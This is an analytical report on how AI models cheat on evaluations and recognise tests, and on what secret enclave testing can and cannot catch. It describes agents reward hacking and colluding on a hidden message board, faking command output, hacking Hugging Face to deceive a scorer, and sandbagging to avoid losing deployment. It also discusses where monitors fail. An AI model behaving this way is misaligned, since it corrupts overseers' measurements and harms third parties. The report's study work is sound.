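How often a model cheats depends heavily on the task. In its 2025 tests, METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because o3 could read the entire scoring function there. Wang and colleagues cite METR for a rate of "more than 30%" of evaluation runs, but that figure apparently covers only RE-Bench, since 43 times 0.7% is about 30%.

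It can be hard to tell a clever solution from a cheat, so *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses programming tasks that no honest solution can pass. The researchers altered the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions. For example, a description might call for a function that returns 4 when the test accepts only 5. They told the models to follow the description, so every pass counted as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench, which has simpler single-file problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong value.

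These rates come from tasks that the models could not complete honestly, so they don't estimate the rates on an ordinary benchmark. But OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that ordinary benchmarks also contain some tasks like this.

Zhong and colleagues also found that instructions can greatly reduce cheating. On one set of tasks, changing the prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, letting models end the run by asking for human help reduced the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. METR's instructions had only forbidden cheating. Perhaps these prompts worked better because they gave the model something else to do when it was stuck.

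More recent models still try to cheat. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers cybersecurity tests in which a model has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string. Each test has rules about which systems the model may attack, and AISI used another model to search the run records for violations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs, but with 475 runs the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the data do not show that it cheated less than GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating.

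AISI counted attempts to cheat, whereas Hamin and Edelman counted successes and found far fewer. Cheating produced the successful solution in at least 4.8% of the logs from the benchmark with the crashed servers. The figure was 0.3% for Cybench, another set of hacking exercises. For SWE-bench Verified, looking up newer code accounted for 0.1% and disabling checks for 0.2%. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so the gap doesn't mean that most attempts fail.

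Even a moderate number of successes can make a score useless. METR usually summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the agent completes half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated such runs:

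- Counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours.
- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it honestly, so the lowest estimate could be too low.

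### Looking up the answer during the test

Benchmarks built from old software bugs are especially easy to cheat on because the fixes are public. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had a model examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Opus found the fix on the public web in 57% of runs and in the project's bundled history in 9%. In 63% of the successful runs, Opus had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out.

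Cursor then removed the project histories and blocked almost all internet access, and Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If 63% of its original successes were copied, they contributed about 55 of the 87.1 points, but the score fell by only 14.1. The model could apparently have solved roughly three quarters of the copied tasks without looking up the answer, though it may have remembered some fixes from training.

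The drop may also overstate the effect of cheating, because a programmer can have an honest reason to use the web, such as reading documentation. The broken tasks that OpenAI found in the benchmark complicate the comparison further, because looking up the original fix may be the only reliable way to pass some of them.

Cursor repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of five models solved. The settings in brackets control how much a model reasons.

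| Model | Ordinary setup | History and web closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8 | 80.5 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3 | 76.1 |

Closing the two routes reversed the order of the bottom three models. A buyer relying on the ordinary scores would have ranked Composer 2.5 above Claude Opus 4.6, which did better when neither had access to the published fixes. Composer, Cursor's own model, had the study's largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, 20.7 points. Cursor has a commercial interest in promoting its private benchmark, but it published a result that made its own product look worse.

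A group of Chinese universities and laboratories found a drop of similar size after closing four such routes in SWE-Bench Pro. According to Vaughan (2026) in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, one of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 points.

Blocking one route may lead a model to try another. Rogero describes how agents tried other commands to get around the block after Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub.

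### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. ExploitGym is a benchmark that, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), requires models to write programs that exploit known security vulnerabilities. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour using about 1,300 records that OpenAI provided. METR's full report (2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to exchange messages.

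*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that on 8 July, an agent that had concluded it could not solve its task legitimately started a message board on an internal server. Within four hours, agents using the board had worked out how ExploitGym generates the secret strings that prove a task is complete, so any of them could have submitted a correct string without exploiting anything.

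But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly inferred that the scoring program would reject answers obtained by obvious cheating. They spent several days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, for example by altering the programs they were supposed to attack. Some ended their own runs early to give the other agents information about the scoring program.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. One agent found login credentials for the site and later got its server to release unrelated files. Within hours, hundreds of agents were using the same method, and about 700 eventually took part. The most common goal in their written reasoning was to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could deceive it. Others sought solutions to particular tasks. An unreleased OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

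Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and OpenAI staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but decided not to stop the evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the day after.

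The incident undermines evaluators' common assumptions that separate runs are independent and that the record of a run shows what the agent did. If one agent passes a cheat to a thousand others, their results are no longer a thousand separate measurements. In more than 7% of the records that METR and Redwood examined, agents had made a command's output look different from the real output. The investigators describe the examples they saw as obvious tests of the technique, and they found no case in which an agent had altered the original records.

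The same month, agents in a routine UK AISI cybersecurity test with open internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

### What an enclave blocks and what it leaves open

An enclave with no outgoing connections would stop an agent from looking up answers online or attacking another company. Trask and colleagues already restrict outgoing messages to protect both sides' secrets. An agent that searched the web for help would probably include part of the secret question in its search, which would then appear in a search company's logs. A double-blind test therefore has to block such searches even if the evaluator isn't worried about cheating.

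This protection does not depend on the enclave's encryption. When an evaluator tests an agent through an API, the model runs on the developer's computers, but the agent's tools can run on the evaluator's machine, where the evaluator can block internet access. Cursor, for example, closed both routes without an enclave.

Cutting the connection also rules out some legitimate tests, such as measuring how well an agent researches a question on the live web. AISI gives models open internet access in some tests to find out what they could do for an attacker. Partial access is difficult to control. Cursor let its agents download software packages from an approved list of sites, but Hamin and Edelman found models that had obtained the answer by installing a newer version of the software they were meant to repair. Loading fixed copies of the necessary packages and web pages into the enclave beforehand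 would be safer, though it would limit the range of tasks.

Encryption does not stop an agent from exploiting a flawed scoring program or an answer file it can open, since both would be inside the enclave with the model. The double-blind design could make this problem worse, because in Trask and colleagues' procedure the evaluator uploads its questions and evaluation code to the same enclave as the model. For an agent test, that would put the scoring program and possibly the answers on the machine where the agent runs commands. Poor separation between agent and grader is the first flaw on Wang and colleagues' list. The evaluator could run the agent in a closed compartment or, better, score its work elsewhere after the run. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from the agent reduced successful cheating to almost zero, although it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

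The larger drawback of secrecy is that the evaluator in a double-blind test has to find any cheating alone. In an ordinary test through an API, both the developer's staff and the evaluator's can read the records. METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol relied partly on incidents that OpenAI's own monitoring had found. Under double-blind testing, the developer also loses examples it could have used to correct the model's training, unless the evaluator describes them without revealing the questions.

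NIST warns that spot checks of the records may miss infrequent behaviour. If a model cheated in 0.3% of runs, as in CAISI's logs from Cybench, an evaluator who read 50 records chosen at random would have only a 14% chance of seeing a case. Screening all the records with another model helps, but not reliably. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, such monitors caught 86 to 89% of cheating on the simpler programming tasks and only 42 to 65% on the more complex ones.

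Evaluators also can't rely on the model to report its own cheating. In AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked about it, and their written reasoning often showed no sign of the cheating. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the forbidden action in 87% of cases. Reasoning can still be useful evidence, but developers often withhold it. AISI, for example, did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. An enclave might help, because a program approved by both sides could search the reasoning for cheating and release only the suspicious passages to the evaluator. METR and OpenAI did something similar without an enclave in 2025, when OpenAI ran METR's detection program on 2,752 past queries and shared 25 of the results.

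A thorough investigation can be expensive. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that METR and Redwood used about $400,000 worth of AI services, on credits provided by OpenAI, to examine the Hugging Face incident. That is roughly $300 per record. A routine check would cost far less, but somebody would have to pay for one in every double-blind test of an agent.

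The evaluator also needs the full records, not just aggregate metrics. With only a total for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could not have known whether the model's time horizon was 11 hours or more than 270.

### Whether tampering would stop the run

Trask and colleagues suggest that an enclave could detect some of this cheating by itself. They speculate that the machine would stop if a model changed its weights, its sandbox (the closed space in which it runs) or its harness (the software that connects it to its tools). An automatic stop would be useful, because OpenAI's staff saw a warning in June and let the evaluation continue. But the enclave hashes each layer of software when loading it, and that hash does not change if something later alters the running program in memory.

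Checking programs each time they load would catch some tampering. In the OpenAI incident, agents put altered versions of their target programs in a storage area and then tried to crash the originals so that the system would load the altered copies when it restarted. If the enclave hashed those programs at every load and rejected any with an unexpected hash, the altered copies would not run. The check would have to cover the target programs as well as the operating system and the main application.

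It would miss an agent that exploited a flaw in a program already running, as the intruder at NEAR AI did in November. It would also miss agents that don't change any protected software, such as one that opens an answer file or one that uses the nine-line exploit for SWE-bench Verified. That exploit is part of the agent's submitted answer, so the scoring program runs it as it would any other submission.

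Stopping the machine would take an additional mechanism that compares the attestation with the expected values and can end the run. In Trask and colleagues' procedure, only the host can end the run. The host in the pilot was Google, which could not see what was happening inside the enclave. AVERI could read the outputs, but nothing in the report suggests that it could watch the run as it happened. If an agent in such an enclave began to misbehave, the host would not know to stop it, unless the approved program included a monitor that could raise an alarm or end the run itself.

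Such a monitor is feasible. It could run outside the agent's compartment, periodically rehash the weights and the scoring program, and keep a log the agent could not edit. The partners would have to build it and test it against agents trying to get past it, and so far they have published no such test.

The pilot could not have shown whether any of this works, because it used single prompts instead of agents. AVERI's staff graded the answers afterwards, so the model had no scoring program to tamper with. But Isaac and colleagues consider cybersecurity testing by government institutes a particularly important use of double-blind evaluations, and those tests would usually have to let an agent run commands. In AISI's tests of that kind, the models tried to cheat in about one run in nine.

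## Models that recognise a test and behave differently

A model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour can distort its score even when the grader and the environment have no flaws. The ability to tell a test from real use is called evaluation awareness. A model may recognise a particular benchmark because it remembers the questions or can work out where they come from. It may also notice that unfamiliar questions read like a test. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent a model from recognising them from memory, but does little to stop it from recognising a test by its style.

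### The model that identified BrowseComp

BrowseComp is a difficult test for agents that search the web. During a run in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a test, identified the test as BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key, according to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026). Encryption may keep web crawlers from collecting readable answers, but it did not stop an agent that had identified the benchmark.

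The model exploited the test environment by taking the answers, but this had little effect on its score. Anthropic corrected the model's system card, the report it publishes with each release, after an improved detector flagged three more "unintended solutions". Marking them wrong lowered the best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a team of agents, the detector flagged 11 solutions. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the agents still solved eight. Some of the flagged runs may have been ordinary leaks, in which an agent came across an answer online without identifying the test.

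### Two kinds of misleading score

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that a safety test measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, not its capabilities. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises such a test, its score will overstate how safe it is in use.

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities can be misleading, because the model may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. One way to test for this is to give a model ten multiple-choice questions in a subject such as biology and let it come across a document in which its developer says it will remove some of the model's knowledge if the score is too high. This gives the model a reason to answer badly.

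Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may misbehave because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Knowing that a model recognised a test is therefore not enough to tell whether its score is too high or too low.

### How well models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. They had nine leading models classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as tests or real conversations. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best model reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

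Li and colleagues at UK AISI and the research programme LASR Labs repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the output was more likely to go to a user or to a grader. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three proprietary families, the newest model did best.

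An AUROC of 0.89 still leaves many errors. If the scores for tests and for real conversations followed bell curves of equal width, a model could identify about 81% of tests while mistaking 19% of real conversations for tests. A model that changed its behaviour whenever it classified a conversation as a test would do so in almost a fifth of real conversations, and its developer would probably notice. A model that changed its behaviour only when its confidence was very high would be harder to catch, and its confidence would be highest on the most artificial tests.

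The measurement also depends on choices that have little to do with recognition. About 11% of the variation in the scores for real conversations came from which model had written the replies. All the models rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The wording of the question mattered too. On programming tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 almost never pointed to a test when asked about the motivation behind the exchange, but usually did when asked about its origin. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, since a model may not think about testing unless someone asks. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

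Researchers can also count how often a model mentions testing unprompted. According to Li and colleagues, the rate of such mentions rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This can happen even if developers don't want it to. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, describes a training run in which the mentions increased even though researchers had removed all the examples that mentioned being tested.

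But a model's mentions of a test are a poor guide to what happens inside it. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared the model's words with its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results, reports that the activations clearly indicated awareness of being tested in 6.8% of the model's turns. The model also mentioned a test in only about one in 23 of those turns, or 0.3% of all turns. In another 0.8% of all turns, it mentioned a test although the activations gave no sign of awareness.

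Open-weight models also distinguish test prompts from real ones internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six of them with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. In every model, the probe at the best layer separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the models use it.

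### Whether recognition changes what a model does

The most sceptical reading is that a model's remark about being tested is a habit of phrasing that doesn't affect its answer. Research from OpenAI supports part of this reading. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. They found that telling the agents they were in an evaluation did not significantly change how often they made the right decision.

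The agents' beliefs about the test's purpose mattered much more. Telling them the correct objective shifted the success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one shifted it in the opposite direction. All six models also did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, whereas the usual worry is that models do better when tested. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective, so these agents may have failed partly because they misunderstood what was being tested.

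Test-like wording may change a model's behaviour even when the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* analysed about 32,000 runs of six models and found that prompt wording predicted changes in refusal rates better than mentions of testing in the models' reasoning did. This is only a correlation, but if it holds up, a model's refusals of artificial prompts would be a poor guide to its refusals of natural ones, whether or not it recognised the test.

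Experiments that alter test recognition inside the model give better evidence that it affects behaviour. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of such an experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers suppressed a pattern in the model's activations that distinguished testing from ordinary conversation. The model then mentioned testing less and misbehaved moderately more often. Suppressing random patterns had a much smaller effect, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the change. Even with the pattern suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved less than an unmodified Claude Sonnet 4.5, so recognition accounted for only part of its good behaviour.

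Newer models may react more strongly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one sentence, which said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single task. The result also fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding better than it first appears to, because the added sentence told the models what the test measured as well as that it was a test.

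Anthropic's own figures suggest that models' recognition of tests now influences many of its safety tests. Anthropic scores transcripts of automated tests for signs in the model's activations that it thought it was being tested and that this affected a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 showed such signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Readers need that estimate to correct the safety results for the effect of recognition.

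Evidence of deliberate underperformance is harder to interpret. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark mentioned testing more than any other model Apollo had examined. In its reasoning, it named Apollo and METR and called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" (traps for misbehaving models). Yet it also acted covertly and underperformed to avoid losing its deployment. It may have been acting out the role the scenario suggested, in which case its behaviour reveals little about what it would do with real stakes.

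Anthropic left the full results of tests involving blackmail and attempted murder out of its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often said that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to show what it would do in a real emergency.

### What secrecy hides from the model

Double-blind evaluation hides the prompts from the developer, but the model still has to read them. Using a reserve set of prompts that no model has processed prevents models from recognising them from memory, and an enclave without web access would have kept Claude Opus 4.6 from fetching BrowseComp's answer key. Neither measure makes a prompt look less like a test, so most of the problem of models behaving differently when tested remains.

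This matters for the pilot because both runs used safety prompts. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* says that experts wrote AILuminate's prompts to be clear-cut and easy to assess, and that "they are not real prompts". Those qualities help graders agree, but they also make a prompt look less like something a user would type. A blunt request for help with a weapon also reveals the test's purpose, and knowing the purpose changed behaviour in Hsu and Arnesen's experiments.

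The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of governments that includes Singapore and the United Kingdom. Its *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators use private questions to reduce contamination, and conditions close to real use instead of "highly artificial or contrived scenarios". The AILuminate run followed the first recommendation much better than the second.

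Trask and colleagues do not discuss whether test recognition affected the pilot, so the size of any effect is unknown. In Li and colleagues' study, the closest relative of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tied for the lowest AUROC, and a smaller model is unlikely to recognise tests better. But Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.87, so recognition would probably be a greater problem if the partners repeated the pilot with a current model.

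An enclave could also make a test easier to recognise. An agent that normally has internet access might treat the lack of it as a sign of a test. The developer also knows that every prompt in the enclave comes from an evaluator, and could say so in the model's standing instructions. The check for approved functions would not necessarily catch this, so an evaluator should ask to read those instructions.

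An evaluator could measure the problem fairly easily, because Li and colleagues' method needs no access to weights. In a separate run, the evaluator could follow each secret prompt with the method's questions to the model in the enclave. The developer would not see the prompts, and the evaluator could report, alongside the safety score, how recognisable they were as tests. The evaluator would need real conversations for comparison, preferably with the same model.

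### Prompts drawn from real use

Testing a model on real user questions removes most of the clues that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for misbehaviour.

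The new models recognised these prompts as tests about as rarely as they did real traffic, and far less often than they did traditional test prompts. The method also predicted behaviour after release fairly well. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half, it correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use web search just to do arithmetic, which was 21 times too low.

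Outside evaluators usually can't use this method because the conversations are private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Using about 100,000 of these conversations, it predicted problem rates for three GPT-5 models that were, on average, within about a factor of three of the real ones. The errors were about 37 times larger for problems typical of agents, because few people were using agents when WildChat was collected.

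An enclave could help here, although the partners do not propose it. Volunteers could give an evaluator their conversations on condition that no AI company sees them, and the evaluator could test the model on them in the enclave. Unlike WildChat, these conversations would stay out of training data. Alternatively, the developer could supply its own users' conversations, while the evaluator supplied a hidden grading program and received only the rates of misbehaviour. The developer would then know the prompts, so it should draw the sample only after its weights were in the enclave. The evaluator would also have to trust that the sample was fair.

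Real conversations cannot replace safety prompts altogether. Even a sample of 100,000 has only a 95% chance of including a problem that occurs in 0.003% of conversations. A government institute that wants to know how a model responds to requests about nerve agents will still have to write the requests, and can at best make them resemble messages from real users.

### Looking inside a model without holding its weights

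Examining a model's activations can reveal what it has noticed but not said. Anthropic used a method that translates activations into ordinary text when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested and did not say so.

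Trask and colleagues list this kind of examination among the tests that normally require the weights. Evaluators who work through an API cannot do it, and Ivanov guesses that Apollo had no such access when it tested Opus 4.6. An approved program in an enclave could summarise activations as well as token probabilities, for example by reporting the share of prompts for which the activations indicated that the model recognised a test.

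The approval procedure suits some of these methods better than others. Researchers usually explore a model by trying one idea after another, and in an enclave each attempt would need both sides' consent. The evaluator would also need some information about the model's layers, which a developer may want to redact. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method trains two copies of the model, a much larger job than the pilot's single GPU was meant to handle. Google could train such a tool itself, but the evaluator would then depend on the company to interpret the model.

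A probe also needs examples of real use, or it may learn to detect something else, such as formal language. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that nobody can validate a probe without data from deployment, which the developer holds. The developer could load that data into the enclave, where the evaluator's program could use it without showing it to anyone.

The most useful experiment would probably be a version of Anthropic's. An approved program would run the secret prompts twice, once normally and once with the model's internal pattern for recognising tests suppressed, and AVERI or another evaluator would compare the rates of unsafe answers. Releasing only those two rates would reveal almost nothing about the model's weights. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 6% would require roughly 1,900 prompts in each run, treating the runs as independent samples.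 A clear rise would be evidence that the ordinary score overstated the model's safety, but the absence of a rise would be weaker evidence that the score was accurate, because the program might have suppressed the wrong pattern.

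## What outsiders cannot check when a test is secret

An evaluator could publish the two rates from such an experiment without revealing the prompts, but readers could not check them. The enclave protects the developer and the evaluator from each other, but it does not protect readers. They have to trust that the evaluator asked sound questions, graded fairly and left nothing important out of the report. With a public benchmark, anyone can download the questions and look for mistakes. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, found dozens of faulty tasks in a benchmark that engineers had already screened.

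### Errors that outsiders find in public tests

Researchers at Stanford have developed a faster way to find bad questions, described in *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Statistical methods from measurement theory pick out questions that unusually many models get wrong. A language model then examines these questions and explains what might be wrong with them, and people review the ones it flags. Across nine popular benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had demonstrable flaws. This figure measures the method's precision, not the share of all questions that are flawed or the number of flaws the method missed. The researchers also say that as many as one in twenty benchmarks are invalid, but the article does not explain what makes a benchmark invalid.

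Some of the flaws were easy to fix once somebody saw them. In one benchmark, the scoring program rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00" because the listed answer was "$5". After the researchers corrected the flaws in one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place.

The Stanford method needs answers from many models to the same questions. In the pilot, only one model had ever answered the reserve prompts, so even AVERI, which could read them, had no pattern across models to examine. If later models answered the same prompts in an enclave, the evaluator could calculate the statistics without publishing anything.

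Other faults lie in a benchmark's design, and outsiders can find those without seeing the questions. For *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. About 27% relied on convenience sampling, or choosing questions because they are easy to get. The reviewers worked from published papers, so outsiders could review a secret benchmark in the same way if its owner described how it was made.

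Such descriptions are often missing even for public benchmarks. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 studies for the European Commission's research centre and report that it is often hard to trace who made a dataset, when, and how. They chose studies that criticise benchmarks, so their review cannot show how common each fault is. But they reasonably demand that benchmarks meet the same standards of transparency as the models they test.

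Secret grading is a particular problem for safety tests because unsafe responses are rare. Suppose a model responds unsafely to 4% of prompts, and the graders miss a quarter of those responses and wrongly fail 2% of the safe ones. They would report

0.04 × 75% + 0.96 × 2% = 3.0% + 1.9% = 4.9%.

The total looks about right, but nearly two fifths of the reported violations would be mistakes. If a second model had the same true rate but answered in a more cautious style, so that graders never failed it by mistake, it would score 3.0% and look much safer. A reader who saw only the two totals could not tell that the models had the same true rate.

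### FrontierMath and the interests of evaluators

The best-known dispute over a secret benchmark was about money and access to the test, FrontierMath. Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024 as a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

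In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's founders, then confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. He said Epoch AI could not disclose the partnership until around the o3 announcement and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. A verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems.

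Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access from the start. It also set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The released model differed from the December one, the set of problems had changed, and OpenAI may have let the earlier model use more computing power, so this score is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems.

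An enclave would not have helped, because OpenAI had obtained the problems through its agreement with the benchmark's maker. Readers in December needed to know who had paid for the test and who had the answers, and they could not have learned either from the score.

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access to its models. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but the companies still decide whom to admit. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to allowing evaluations will create meaningful oversight. A commenter on the forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* takes seriously the concern that evaluators may keep quiet for fear of losing API access, but thinks it unfair to criticise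 them merely for having worked at AI companies. The commenter argues that expertise is rare, that people also move between financial regulators and the firms they regulate, and that critics would do better to point to particular decisions.

The double-blind method still depends on the developer, since the evaluation can't run until the developer uploads the model's weights. The method may even make criticism harder to assess. If an evaluator published a damaging result and the developer disputed it, neither the developer nor the public could look at the prompts to see who was right.

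AVERI takes no money from leading AI companies, but it has an interest in the pilot's success. According to MINT Research, AVERI endorsed an Illinois bill that the governor signed in July 2026. From January 2028, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. A successful pilot helps the case for such laws by showing that outsiders can test a model without endangering its weights, regardless of how well Gemini scores.

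### How closely the partners worked together

The developer, the host, the toolmaker and the evaluators of the pilot wrote its technical report together. Fifteen of the 30 authors list Google, the company under test, as an affiliation. Nine list OpenMined, four AVERI, two MLCommons and one Singapore's AI Safety Institute. These add up to 31 because the first author, Andrew Trask, lists both Google and OpenMined.

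The partners also had older ties. OpenMined names Google among the early funders of PySyft, and thanks AVERI's Miles Brundage, Google's William Isaac and more than twenty others as people who "stewarded" the software. AVERI also worked on AILuminate in a working group that included the AI developers Amazon and Anthropic, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

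None of this was hidden, and a first trial could hardly have happened otherwise. Only Google could adapt its model's software to the enclave, and only OpenMined knew PySyft well enough to connect the two sides. Benchmark criteria also benefit from the knowledge of people who build models. Trask and colleagues say these early efforts needed a lot of coordination, and they disclose several weaknesses in their own design, including Google's role in verifying the attestation.

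Still, every author belongs to an organisation that took part. The report is good evidence that the procedure can be carried out, because any partner could have contradicted a false account. It is weaker evidence that the procedure is secure or that an evaluator without these ties would get the same cooperation. A team that had no part in the design could better test both.

### The dispute over the name

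Stella Biderman, a co-author of Schaeffer and colleagues' contamination study, objected to the term "double-blind". She argued that it means something else in science and peer review, and that hiding the model's identity from the evaluator would reduce bias. Trask replied that each side was blind to the other's asset.

In double-blind peer review, authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities, which stops a reviewer from favouring a famous name. In the pilot, AVERI's staff knew that they were grading a Google model. That knowledge could affect how they judged a borderline answer. Hiding the weights from them could not, because having a model's weights does not make its maker easier to recognise from its answers.

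Trask's use of "double-blind" describes the method accurately, but a reader who knows the term from medicine may assume that the graders were blind too. "Mutual secrecy", which Trask and colleagues also use, would be clearer, and so would "mutual privacy", Bucknall and colleagues' earlier term for the underlying problem.

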